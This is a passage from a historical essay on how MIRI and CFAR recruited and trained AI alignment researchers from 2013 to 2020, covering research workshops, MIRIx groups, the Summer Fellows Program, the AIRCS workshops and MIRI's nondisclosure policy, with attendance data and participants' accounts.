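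Fallenstein later showed that the resulting system was unsound. It is vulnerable to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that must eventually press a button never does, because it keeps proving that a later version of itself will. So MIRI's researchers refuted one another, at least on technical points. Soares reported the flaw in his guide and listed both Fallenstein's paper and the original.

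The April 2013 workshop led to a paper on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma that needs no exact copies. Each program can read the other's source code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. This looks circular, since each seems to be waiting for the other, but Löb's theorem resolves it in a few steps:

1. Let *C* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If *C* is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *C* is true.
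3. The system can prove step 2, so it can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C*".
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *C*, and both programs cooperate.

A program of this kind also defects against one that always defects, because there is no proof that such an opponent will cooperate. The theorem that made self-trust so difficult is also what lets programs of this kind cooperate with each other. Results like this help explain why people who enjoyed logic wanted to come back.

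Some results were negative. In July 2013, participants studied reasoners that learn general laws from examples, becoming certain in the limit of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this property". They proved that such a reasoner can end up giving zero probability to true statements of the slightly more complicated form "for every number there is another that...". The topic in September was decision theory. Participants included Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, who had worked on the subject on LessWrong, and Gary Drescher, who had reached similar ideas independently.

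### Who came back, and who joined the staff

The rosters show roughly how much the workshops depended on the same people. For each workshop, the table gives the number of attendees who appear on the roster of any earlier MIRI workshop, and the number whom MIRI lists as its own staff at that workshop or a later one. Soares counts as staff because he became executive director.

| Workshop | Attendees | Had attended before | Worked for MIRI then or later |
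|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 5 (42%) |
| May 2014 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 4 (44%) |
| November 2016 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 9 (69%) |

Only four people had been to a workshop before April 2013, and all four returned, so the share of returners could not have been any higher. The change in that share is therefore not clear evidence that the group was closing to newcomers. MIRI describes everyone at the May 2014 workshop, and most of those at the November 2016 one, as veterans of past workshops, which suggests that it chose them for their experience.

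The staff figures are also less striking than they look. Six of the nine in November 2016 already worked for MIRI, so their attendance isn't evidence of recruitment. Of the other seven, three later joined the staff and a fourth, Alex Zhu, attended a 2018 workshop for research interns as one of MIRI's participants. The affiliations are sometimes out of date (MIRI still listed Soares under Google a month after it hired him), and the count omits anyone who joined the staff but never attended another workshop.

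MIRI also used the workshops to look for employees, so it would have hired some attendees even if the week in Berkeley had not changed their plans. The rosters do not list the people it turned down.

MIRI's six introductory workshops of 2015 are better evidence of what happened to newcomers. Each covered one topic from the agenda. Together they had 40 visitors from outside MIRI, 35 of whom had not been to an earlier workshop. Ten of the 40 appear on a later roster of named participants. Five of them returned for workshops on machine learning, and two for a workshop on type theory and automated proof. The other three, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, returned to work on the agenda and later joined MIRI's staff.

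Three visitors, roughly one in thirteen, became MIRI researchers. That was a good result for an institute of MIRI's size, especially since a weekend is a short time to change anyone's career. But the programme doesn't seem to have been hard to leave. Most visitors spent three days on decision theory or logical uncertainty and went back to their universities and companies.

People who couldn't get to a workshop could publish on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website for unpolished partial results. Soares called this the fastest way to start contributing, since a reader could find an open problem, solve it and post a link to the solution. Outsiders often found the posts hard to understand. By March 2019, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which cover all kinds of alignment research, had replaced the site, so newcomers could find MIRI's problems alongside rival ones.

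### MIRIx

The local groups began when Garrabrant and a few others wanted to run events like MIRI's without waiting for MIRI to hold them. They called theirs something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI objected that the name implied it was in charge and suggested "MIRIx", after TEDx, the name for independently organized versions of TED's conferences.

MIRI then adopted the idea. It offered to reimburse the expenses of mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who organized their own workshops, and sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting, in person or over Skype, to give tutorials. It asked little in return. A few friends could read MIRI's papers together, work at a whiteboard and go out to dinner, or a group could spend several days on a particular problem. One casual LessWrong meetup planned to discuss AI and possibly MIRIx workshops.

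MIRI said it was paying because it wanted more people to think about AI safety, and because it wanted to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and people to hire. For participants, the groups also met the need Soares had felt when he was studying alone. In the comments on his LessWrong guide, two strangers discovered that each was a quarter of the way through a discrete mathematics textbook, and agreed to keep each other to a schedule. Participants also had their own opinions about the agenda, and one emailed the MIRIx mailing list to argue for a much more concerted effort on how an agent could learn about a world that contains it.

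MIRI's list of groups has 15 entries in ten countries. Five were in the United States and two in England, and the others included groups in Canberra, Kagoshima, Prague and Zagreb. The list includes organizers but no papers or results, so the people involved are the best available evidence of what the groups achieved.

Los Angeles and Tel Aviv did best by that measure. Only two of the 18 organizers on the list appear on MIRI's workshop rosters. Alex Mennen of the Los Angeles group was one of MIRI's participants at the 2018 workshop for research interns, and Vanessa Kosoy, who helped run the Tel Aviv group, attended the first introductory workshop on logical uncertainty in 2015. Los Angeles also had an unusual concentration of people interested in these problems. Two of the three future MIRI employees at the introductory workshops came from its universities, Garrabrant from UCLA and Demski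 from USC. They may have found the group useful, or the group may have existed because people like them already lived there.

No organizer from Fort Collins, Kagoshima or Stockholm appears on a roster. If local groups had reliably produced agent-foundations researchers, more of their organizers would probably have turned up in Berkeley. But a reading group that introduced a dozen people to AI safety would still have met the first of MIRI's aims without leaving any public trace, and its members may have gone into other kinds of alignment work.

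The programme became more active again in 2019, when MIRI released a field guide to running a research group. Daniel Hermann was starting a group in Irvine, California, the Seattle group was restarting, and organizers in Vancouver were looking for more members. MIRI said it did not want to become "the bottleneck or authority" on what kinds of thinking people should do about agents, and hoped the groups would do original research, not just read other people's work. By 2024, MIRI had discontinued MIRIx.

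## 2015–2019: The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

In July 2015 MIRI paid the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to run the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course that trained people to do technical research on alignment. The program was free to participants and ran every summer until 2019. It gave MIRI far more time than its weekend workshops did to teach people and to decide whether to hire them.

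### Why CFAR took it on

CFAR mostly ran workshops on general reasoning for paying customers. These were popular by the end of 2014, but CFAR wanted to help people solve the world's most important problems, and satisfied customers didn't prove that it could. Its main goal for 2015 was therefore a "minimum strategic product", a programme that could sometimes make people capable of direct work on a problem short of talent.

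AI alignment was a natural choice. In CFAR's (2017) case studies, Soares said MIRI had been so short of candidates since 2013 that if one of its researchers had not joined, it would probably have had a smaller team instead of hiring someone else. CFAR had also already helped MIRI hire Benja Fallenstein, who had been reluctant to leave her PhD programme for reasons she found hard to articulate. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a CFAR staff member. They used techniques such as goal factoring, in which people list what they get from an activity and look for other ways to get it. She decided that the drawbacks of leaving were fixable and made plans to join MIRI.

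Because of the new direction, CFAR held only four of its standard workshops in 2015, fewer than half as many as the year before, and its net revenue from them fell by about $107,000. It also mostly dropped its other goals for the year. One was to score participants' usefulness before and after its programmes, but CFAR found the score unwieldy and "interpersonally tricky" to use regularly. Regular scores could have helped to separate the effects of CFAR's teaching from the effects of how it selected participants.

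### Five summers

The first edition was a last-minute idea, announced after many people had already made summer plans. The organizers said they would run it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They interviewed applicants and looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but set no formal prerequisites. Some fellows would know the Sequences well, and others would be new to them.

The organizers considered waiting a year but went ahead, partly because AI risk had recently become more respectable and mathematicians who would have been hard to interest before were now applying. One LessWrong reader doubted that this mattered, and guessed that most of the people who wanted to come had cared about AI risk before it went mainstream. If that guess was right, the programme deserves less credit, because long-standing LessWrong readers had less to learn from three weeks with MIRI than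 newly interested mathematicians did.

The 2016 edition lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, who ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. In 2017 the organizers renamed the program the AI Summer Fellows Program. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists it with three research workshops, one on Paul Christiano's agenda, so MIRI was giving some time to prosaic alignment by then.

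For 2018 the organizers planned an 18-day programme with 20 to 24 participants, and MIRI staff interviewed the finalists. The announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, defines alignment broadly but lists crash courses in only three research topics: reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. All three came from the part of MIRI's agenda on highly reliable agents. A newcomer could easily have concluded that these were the main technical problems of alignment.

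The dates also affected who could come. One commenter on the announcement would have been interested in attending, but the programme clashed with three major AI conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning. The organizers replied that academic calendars and staff availability had left them little choice, but that they would consider the conferences next time. Even if unintended, a clash like this can reduce the number of machine-learning researchers who attend.

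In 2019 the programme returned to its old name and ran from 9 to 24 August in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. The organizers offered "a breadth-first grounding in the MIRI perspective on AI safety". They sought people interested in embedded agency, the newer name for much of the agent-foundations agenda, and directed those with more of a computer-science background to the shorter AIRCS workshops. They also wanted participants to understand the main disagreements among leading researchers and be able to evaluate others' alignment proposals.

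### The 2019 application

MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* contains some small tests of reasoning. In one, an applicant has two bags, one containing two red marbles and the other containing one red and three blue. The applicant picks a bag at random, draws a red marble, and must give the probability that the next marble from the same bag is also red. The first draw was certain to be red from the all-red bag and had a 1 in 4 chance of being red from the mixed bag. The all-red bag is therefore four times as likely, with a probability of 4/5. Only that bag could still contain a red marble, so the answer is 80%. Someone who had read Yudkowsky's essays would have found this familiar, because his cancer-screening example uses the same kind of calculation.

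Another question is whether a coin must have a 1/3 chance of landing on its side if, in an infinite universe, infinitely many people see it land heads, infinitely many see tails, and infinitely many see it land on its side. It needn't, because infinite groups aren't always equally common. For example, there are infinitely many multiples of a thousand, but most whole numbers are not multiples of a thousand.

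MIRI also asked applicants to explain embedded agency as they would to a bright middle schooler. A good mathematician who had never heard of the idea could look it up, but the question favoured people who already knew MIRI's recent work. Applicants did not have to accept MIRI's answers, however. MIRI asked them for a technical claim they disagreed with, and suggested looking for one in the work of Yudkowsky and Garrabrant as well as Christiano and other researchers outside MIRI. It said much of the programme's value came from "constructive intellectual disagreement".

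### Where a fellow could meet other approaches

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* gives the timetable in four phases:

1. A four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a rest day.
2. A two-day course in MIRI's research agenda.
3. Three days of working together on research topics, much as at a MIRI research workshop, followed by a day off.
4. Three days of other activities. These included forecasting practice, private conversations with MIRI researchers, discussions of "security mindset" (roughly, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail) and planning for future research.

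The retreat gave fellows tools for questioning their plans, which they could have used to decide against alignment research altogether. But the retreat came before the technical material, when newcomers knew least about the choices within the field. The course and the joint research then concentrated on MIRI's projects, which offered some variety because MIRI had recently added a machine learning agenda to its theoretical one.

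The final phase was probably the best time to raise doubts, since a fellow could ask a researcher in private why decision theory mattered more than, say, learning human preferences from behaviour. But the researcher worked for MIRI, and the fellow might have been hoping to work there too. MIRI mentions no outside speakers in its description of the fellowship.

That year MIRI also co-hosted a 22-day colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to help a person while still learning what the person wants. Christiano also spoke, and MIRI reported that a workshop on specifying preferences attracted the most excitement. MIRI therefore engaged with rival approaches more at an event for established researchers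 than in its course for newcomers, who had more to gain from hearing about them.

The later editions included a day on which everyone wrote posts for the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 posts that attendees wrote on 10 July 2018. Several were on subjects from the crash courses, including one on logical uncertainty and functional decision theory. In 2019, participants wrote 34 posts in less than 24 hours, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1*.

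At least 13 of the 34 posts listed in Pace (2019), *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*, have titles that refer to agents, logic, decision theory, Newcomb's problem or utility functions. Others concern neural networks, the speed of AI progress and a board game. One is called *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, after the choice in Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky had argued against, and another is called *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment*. Titles are a crude guide to what people think, and MIRI staff wrote a few of the posts. Still, the fellows evidently felt free to disagree in public, and on subjects they chose themselves. Many chose MIRI's subjects, which is unsurprising because MIRI had selected the group partly for an interest in embedded agency.

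### How many fellows MIRI hired, and whether that was a success

In 2016 MIRI credited the first programme with one full-time and two part-time researchers. If the programme met the organizers' minimum of 14 participants, that is at most about 21% of them. MIRI said it was more concerned with teaching problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition, and with giving people an intensive introduction to its research, than with finding employees.

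Soares called the 2015 programme a "resounding success". When a LessWrong commenter questioned this, Soares explained that he had expected it to nudge a few people slightly towards becoming alignment researchers someday. He would count it as a resounding success if at least one very talented person became a researcher because of it. He would have been very surprised if it had turned half the attendees into researchers.

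The commenter imagined CFAR telling participants to look left, right and in 12 other directions, because only one of them would benefit much. He agreed that the programme might have been worthwhile, but found it odd to call it a resounding success by a standard that CFAR could never use to advertise it. A mathematician who had helped defend the programme on LessWrong replied that it had been free and experimental, unlike CFAR's paid workshops. He thought the programme had produced two excellent researchers for MIRI, and that any project that turned a few top people into full-time safety researchers for less than $100,000 was extremely effective.

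Both were right about different things. A funder should care about the total benefit, even if nearly all of it comes from one participant. Someone deciding whether to give up three weeks of summer should care more about what happens to a typical participant, and can learn very little from three hires about the other eleven or more.

The hiring figures may also understate how many people the programme persuaded. The same mathematician said that by the end several other fellows were willing to join MIRI, and that he would have voted to hire them if there had been more money and staff.

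MIRI's later announcements add limited evidence of the program's results. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) describes the 2019 program as "very successful" but supports this with examples of posts from the writing day, not with hires. Of the five research staff that MIRI lists as hired in 2017, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had been a fellow in 2015. Some other fellows took smaller steps. Linda Linsefors wrote posts at the 2018 writing day, and by late August she was one of MIRI's participants at a workshop for research interns that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI described in CHAI (2018). Daniel Herrmann, who also wrote at the 2018 writing day, was starting the MIRIx group in Irvine a year later.

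### Scott Garrabrant

MIRI's full-time hire from 2015 was almost certainly Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student in mathematics at UCLA. He is the programme's best-known success, and his *History of the Development of Logical Induction* records in unusual detail what he was doing before he arrived.

In June 2013 Garrabrant wrote his first LessWrong post, about combining different probabilities for the same event. By December he had a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and he described it to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski was almost the only other person working on the same problem. In April 2014 they started the first MIRIx group to think about it. Garrabrant had still not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, and his explanation was "because I was dumb".

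By the time he and Demski visited MIRI that August, he had already given up on his original method. He then set their group a new problem, which he called the Benford test. Under Benford's law, the first digit of many kinds of numbers is 1 about 30.1% of the time. In the test, a reasoner must judge many statements of the form "the first digit of this number is 1", about numbers so large that nobody could compute the digits in time. It should assign each statement a probability of about 30.1%. More generally, when the truth of a series of statements looks random to any quick calculation, the reasoner's probabilities should settle on the frequency with which such statements are true.

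Garrabrant and the group failed for about six months. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, though he considered it ugly. He asked about a summer job at MIRI to write it up, but became a contractor instead. He attended his first MIRI workshop in May and the fellowship two months later.

By then he had two algorithms. One passed the Benford test, and the other, based on Demski's work, settled in the long run on probabilities that were consistent with one another. He wanted one algorithm that did both. At the fellowship he defined an intermediate goal, inductive coherence, which he calls the first noticeable step towards combining the two. He did not find an algorithm that met it, but Fallenstein did a couple of months later.

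In February 2016, while walking to work, he realized that both goals followed from one condition on a betting market. In this market, the reasoner's probability for a statement is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The condition is that no gambler who starts with limited money and can see each day's prices before betting can make unlimited profits.

If tickets on the leading digits keep selling for 50 cents when only 30.1% of them pay out, a gambler can sell them for an average profit of about 20 cents each. If a statement and its negation together cost 90 cents, a gambler can buy both and be sure of owning $1. A market that left either opportunity open forever could not meet the condition. The same day, Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proved that a market could meet the condition if they considered only gamblers whose bets change continuously with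 the prices. Considering only those gamblers was enough to guarantee both of the properties Garrabrant wanted. This work became logical induction, which Soares considered MIRI's most important result in five years.

The fellowship seems to have affected Garrabrant's career more than his choice of problem. He told CFAR that he had a year of graduate school left and was deciding between MIRI and a postdoctoral position in combinatorics. People at the workshop made him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an odd time. He committed to MIRI, finished his PhD in five months and started full time in December 2015. He guessed that without CFAR he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken the postdoc.

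The fellowship therefore both recruited him and confirmed an interest he already had. He had chosen the problem two years earlier and was being paid by MIRI when he arrived, but he had not decided to make it his career. Whether he meets Soares's standard, of someone who would not otherwise have become a researcher, depends on how likely the postdoc was. Even if the postdoc was unlikely, the fellowship may have given MIRI six more months of his work at a productive time.

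His earlier interest was also connected to the entry channels. He found his main collaborator at a LessWrong meetup, and the two kept working together through a local group. He was one of the three visitors to MIRI's introductory workshops who later joined its staff, and when MIRI (2015) announced that it was hiring him and Mihály Bárász, it thanked its fundraiser and its whole summer workshop series. Because several programmes can be given part of the credit for him, adding up the hires that each one reports would count him more than once.

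### Two other fellows from 2015

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a graduate student in logic at Berkeley and already interested in AI safety, but he had assumed he would need several more years of education before he could contribute. At the fellowship he realized he didn't have to wait for permission, and he began helping with Garrabrant's research and preparing MIRI's papers. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists him among four new full-time researchers.

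Eric Bruylant also had a strong interest in AI safety before the fellowship, and had read a great deal about it online. He said the attitude of the people at CFAR was "the exact opposite of learned helplessness", and that he came away with new skills and a social network that helped him act on his ideas. While he was in the Bay Area he heard about Arbital, a startup building a website for discussing complicated subjects. In 2016 he joined it to build its community of users, rather than going into research.

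Bruylant's choice shows that a fellow could do something other than mathematics and still stay close to the group. Arbital grew out of an idea of Yudkowsky's, and all four members of its team had attended a CFAR programme. CFAR chose these case studies to show its effect on existential risk, so they would not have included a fellow who found the three weeks unconvincing and went back to an unrelated career.

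### Evidence from CFAR's alumni

CFAR's 2017 impact report covers a larger group, the 894 alumni CFAR had in June 2017. CFAR judged that 159 of them (18%) were on a high-impact path substantially better than their old one, partly because of CFAR. It scored the size of each improvement from 0.1 to 10. The average gain per participant was about 3.3 times as large for the AI-focused programmes, which included the summer fellowship, as for the ordinary workshops. That figure is the midpoint of two estimates, 3.7 when CFAR gave every programme a person had attended full credit for the improvement and 2.9 when it credited only the first.

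The 3.3-fold difference does not show how much better three weeks of alignment training worked than a general workshop. People who applied to an AI programme were more likely to already want a career in AI safety, and CFAR, which was focusing on AI risk that year, decided which careers counted as high-impact. Only about half the alumni answered the survey.

CFAR also interviewed some of its most successful alumni. All 12 who were working directly on AI safety had known about it before they came to CFAR, and it had already been a major focus for eight. CFAR had recognized most of the successful alumni as especially promising when they first arrived. This suggests that much of CFAR's success came from attracting the right people.

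There is also some evidence that the programmes made a difference. Nine of the 12 did technical work, and for four of them the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR was an AI-focused programme, although only about one in nine of CFAR's programmes had that focus. But CFAR left out five people whose paths it seemed to have hardly affected, which was bound to make its influence look larger. It also acknowledged that its method would tend to miss anyone who would have done more valuable work if they had never attended.

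## 2018–2020: Recruitment workshops and the filtering of applicants

The summer fellowship mainly suited mathematicians, but by 2018 MIRI also wanted programmers. Its researchers had begun building software to test their ideas about alignment and thought good engineers could speed this up. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the target was ten new research staff by the end of 2019. The three added so far included Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in the functional programming language Haskell. To find more, MIRI and CFAR ran a series of short workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS).

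### Four days in Bodega Bay

The AIRCS workshops, which MIRI helped to run, began in February 2018. CFAR's Anna Salamon said there were about nine a year, with around 15 participants at each. In September 2016, CFAR had used a grant to run a similar event for people in machine learning, which combined most of its standard workshop with a day on alignment. AIRCS groups were smaller, to leave time for one-to-one conversations.

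The web page for MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* programme describes four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay. Participants paid nothing, even for flights from abroad. They spent part of the time on reasoning techniques loosely similar to CFAR's usual material and the rest on AI risk, including forecasting, possible research paths, and various people's ideas of where the technical problems lie. MIRI looked for participants in communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit these problems, such as functional programmers.

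MIRI's Colm Ó Riain, posting on LessWrong as colm, wrote that AIRCS lasted five days and focused more on computer science, while the summer fellowship was longer and more mathematical. He said AIRCS took place about every two months, less often than Salamon's figure implies.

Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, said the workshops were open only to people whom Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, "arbitrarily deems" to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. Soares put that bar at about the level of a very good Google programmer. Applicants did not need a PhD, a machine learning background or research experience. The organizers interpreted "computer scientist" loosely and invited at least one economist.

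Because AIRCS was largely for recruiting engineers, it is weak evidence about how people came to agent foundations. Someone hired through it might have spent years writing Haskell without working on logical uncertainty. But Soares described both agent foundations and MIRI's new research as ways of becoming less confused about alignment, and he warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new projects either. AIRCS is therefore better evidence of how MIRI judged whether people shared its view of the problem than of how it found theorists.

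### A job candidate among the participants

The most detailed account of an AIRCS workshop comes from Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher from France who had worked mostly on logic and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines. In February 2019 he saw a post in which Shlegeris urged software engineers in effective altruism to apply to MIRI if they could imagine working there. Arthur thought MIRI's research looked fun, but he told his interviewer that he was not convinced AI was a serious risk.

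He took an online quiz and had two hour-long interviews, one of them technical. MIRI then asked him to do a two-day programming task and come to a workshop before it decided on an internship. It paid him more for two hours of the task than a French PhD student earned in a day.

Most sessions at the workshop lasted 70 minutes, and the staff repeated them so that everyone could attend in a small group. In one, Shlegeris argued from the number and firing rate of neurons that a supercomputer should already be able to simulate a human brain, and asked what was wrong with the argument. Arthur's real answer was that having hardware that could run a program isn't enough, because somebody has to work out how to write the program, and most programs fail at first. He gave a shorter answer about having to simulate the brain's environment, partly because he found the real one hard to put into words. He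 also thought his real answer probably wouldn't have helped him get the job.

The reasoning exercises were awkward for the same reason. Participants applied CFAR's techniques to a personal problem, and one of Arthur's biggest problems was that he needed a job. The person helping him with it might later have a say in whether he got one. He also took part in "circling", a group exercise in noticing and describing one's feelings, while wondering how his honesty would affect his application. A MIRI staff member told him to think of the week as a chance to meet people rather than a job interview. Half a week after the workshop ended, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to take his application further for the moment.

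Arthur suspected that his doubts had counted against him. He had said openly that he thought the risk was lower than the staff believed, and one of them had told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand it. After a long discussion, he concluded that the staff were much more optimistic than he was about the pace of research, and so expected advanced AI much sooner. He left unconvinced, but with a better idea of why they disagreed.

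Shlegeris replied publicly that Arthur was really smart and a good programmer, and confirmed that he had done well on the two-day task. Before the workshop, Shlegeris's best guess had been that Arthur lacked the background in AI safety to be a good fit at MIRI immediately. He invited Arthur anyway because it would have been very good if that guess was wrong. The workshop did determine whether MIRI made an offer, which Shlegeris thought was reasonable. He agreed that combining a workshop with an assessment was awkward, but believed he had warned Arthur about it. Arthur conceded that he might have forgotten the warning.

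Salamon corrected Arthur on other points. He had thought she was giving participants a rule against discussing the details of AI safety with people who hadn't asked about them. She said it was a personal habit, with exceptions. She also said that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that she hoped participants would go on to a variety of careers in AI safety. Arthur acknowledged that he had misremembered some things after five intense days, and said he had appreciated the workshop overall.

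MIRI tested the applicant's programming and found it good enough, but the recruiter said it made no offer because he had insufficient background in AI safety. Nobody at MIRI said it had turned him down for disagreeing. But a lack of background is hard to separate from disagreement in practice. People usually acquire a background in AI safety by reading about it for a long time, and those who find the first few arguments unconvincing tend to stop. An employer who selects for background will therefore select for agreement too, even if it doesn't mean to. This is a form of intake filtering, which means choosing applicants by traits or beliefs that predict agreement with a research framing.

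The filter allowed exceptions. Kmett had attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with other functional programmers without giving them a bad impression of MIRI. He said that he and MIRI had somewhat different goals for the world, and that he worked where those goals overlapped. Soares gave him a lot of freedom to choose his projects. But Kmett had a reputation and skills that MIRI badly wanted, and an unknown applicant could not expect the same freedom.

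MIRI could also lose applicants by accident. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, Viktoriya describes applying for a software engineering job that February. The testing company told her she had done particularly well on MIRI's quiz, but Shlegeris rejected her the same day and sent a list of tasks, each about a week's work, that could get her reconsidered. She completed one. Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted hiring and that he would put her on a list of people to contact afterwards. Nobody had contacted her by the time she published her account in 2022. She suspected that the pandemic was largely an excuse and that MIRI wanted people with new research ideas. A former staff member said instead that MIRI had kept track of applications but nobody checked whether applicants were getting answers, and that those who were hard to evaluate often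 waited a long time.

### What an applicant could find out

Arthur left the workshop without knowing what work he would have done if MIRI had hired him. He had hoped to learn why it wanted developers, but by the end he felt it would be in bad taste to ask. He could not have learned much from published research either, because in November 2018, several months before he applied, MIRI had announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

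Soares gave several reasons for the policy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. It also couldn't predict whether an insight about alignment would help people build more powerful AI. He said that publishing something like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, would be harmless because it makes a calculation more trustworthy without making it faster. But publishing might do harm if MIRI's work turned out to be more like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning. Researchers also reported thinking more freely at retreats where they knew their discussions would stay private.

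He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including for recruitment. MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations with potential researchers, and would get less criticism from visitors and outside scientists. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the step was useful if only because others would learn from its consequences. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *On MIRI's new research directions* found the policy quite sensible, reasoning that people who achieve a lot tend to concentrate on very few things.

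The policy changed how newcomers could test the framing. The older problems in agent foundations were still public, so a student could look for a flaw in a paper on logical induction. But an engineer considering the new projects had no comparable papers to check, and had to rely on conversations with the staff and a general sense of whether to trust them. MIRI could no longer judge these applicants by their contributions to published work. Both sides probably had to depend more on in-person meetings such as the AIRCS workshops.

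In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor recalls that many of her colleagues were working on secret projects around 2017. MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another about their work, because someone might then have to reveal that a project was secret. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also says people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that public discussion could bring it closer. Taylor was on staff and left before MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, so her account is only indirect evidence of what applicants experienced after 2018.

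Taylor goes further about hiring, writing that everything she knew about getting a job at MIRI pointed towards having "little mental resistance to organizational narratives". This is one person's inference, and she made it while explaining why she had been slow to trust her own judgement. But she also recalls that before joining she had independently reached several ideas found in the Sequences, including that it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Much of her agreement with MIRI therefore came before the job, which is consistent with MIRI attracting people who already shared its views.

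Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood on a few points and that the two of them had regularly miscommunicated before she left. He discussed one example at length, about a plan for using advanced AI, and did not address her remarks on hiring. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, also replied, saying that Taylor had belonged to a circle around a former head of MIRI who regarded both organizations as corrupt. That would be a reason to read her interpretations with care, but it has little bearing on whether MIRI told researchers not to discuss their projects.

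### Was CFAR a funnel into MIRI?

Taylor's memoir started a long argument on LessWrong in October 2021, partly about CFAR's purpose. One commenter guessed that CFAR had become "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else". Salamon answered that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was.

Some readers found this hard to reconcile with other comments that described CFAR and MIRI as completely different organizations. A former CFAR staff member replied by dividing the history into two periods:

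- From 2015 to 2018, CFAR was mostly not a funnel, judging by its total effort, its programmes and what it taught. It did run a few programmes to steer promising people towards MIRI, including the summer fellowship, and its staff kept an eye out for likely candidates at ordinary workshops.
- From 2018 to 2020, AIRCS grew from a largely independent project that borrowed CFAR's logistical support into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Finding people who might work on MIRI's projects was one of its main purposes.

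Salamon accepted the 60% figure but gave no breakdown of staff time or money. The former staff member did not endorse a number. Another reader took Salamon to mean 2018 to 2020, which fits the staff member's account. One person complained that stressing that the figure no longer held in 2021 was misleading, though probably not deliberately so, because the pandemic had stopped nearly all of CFAR's public programmes by then.

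How much the workshops' recruiting purpose should concern anyone depends partly on whether participants knew about it. MIRI stated it openly in the September 2018 post *Summer MIRI Updates*, where it listed the invitation-only workshops among the programmes that served its hiring goals and said they were for potential future hires with strong engineering backgrounds. But a programmer who came because a friend had nominated them might not have read the post, and could reasonably have expected a general discussion of AI risk.

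The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020. MIRI had covered their direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them, in order to recruit for specific research programmes. Salamon said the workshops didn't return after vaccines became available mainly because MIRI had discontinued those programmes. She was interested in running similar workshops, less specific to MIRI, with other organizations if they would share the costs.

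### An invented example of selection and teaching

Suppose 200 people apply to an alignment summer school, and 60 of them already favour agent foundations over other approaches. The organizers admit 40 applicants, most of whom favour it, and by the end of the school two of the others do too.

| Group | Number who favour agent foundations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 applicants | 60 | 30% |
| The 40 admitted, on arrival | 30 | 75% |
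| The same 40, at the end | 32 | 80% |

The share of people who favoured agent foundations was 30% among applicants, 75% after filtering and 80% among graduates. Filtering accounts for 45 of the 50 percentage points, and change during the programme for only 5. Comparing graduates directly with applicants could therefore overstate how persuasive the school was. The 5 points are also a net figure. Perhaps three people came to favour agent foundations and one gave it up.

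The teaching could still have been persuasive despite its small effect, because strict filtering leaves a programme with few people to persuade. Only ten of the people admitted were unconvinced at the start, and the net change of two amounts to one in five of them. If the organizers had drawn 40 names at random, about 12 would have favoured agent foundations and 28 would not. If one in five of those 28 had been persuaded, about 18 of the 40, or 44%, would have favoured it at the end. The teaching effect would then have been 14 points with the same lessons.

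To separate the effects, researchers would need to ask all applicants, including those later rejected, about their beliefs before the organizers made their decisions. Applicants should answer these questions separately from their applications, because people who want a place will be tempted to say what the organizers hope to hear. Researchers would also need the scores and reasons behind each decision, and answers to the same questions at the end of the programme. They should also follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place. Ideally, the organizers would choose at random among the borderline candidates.

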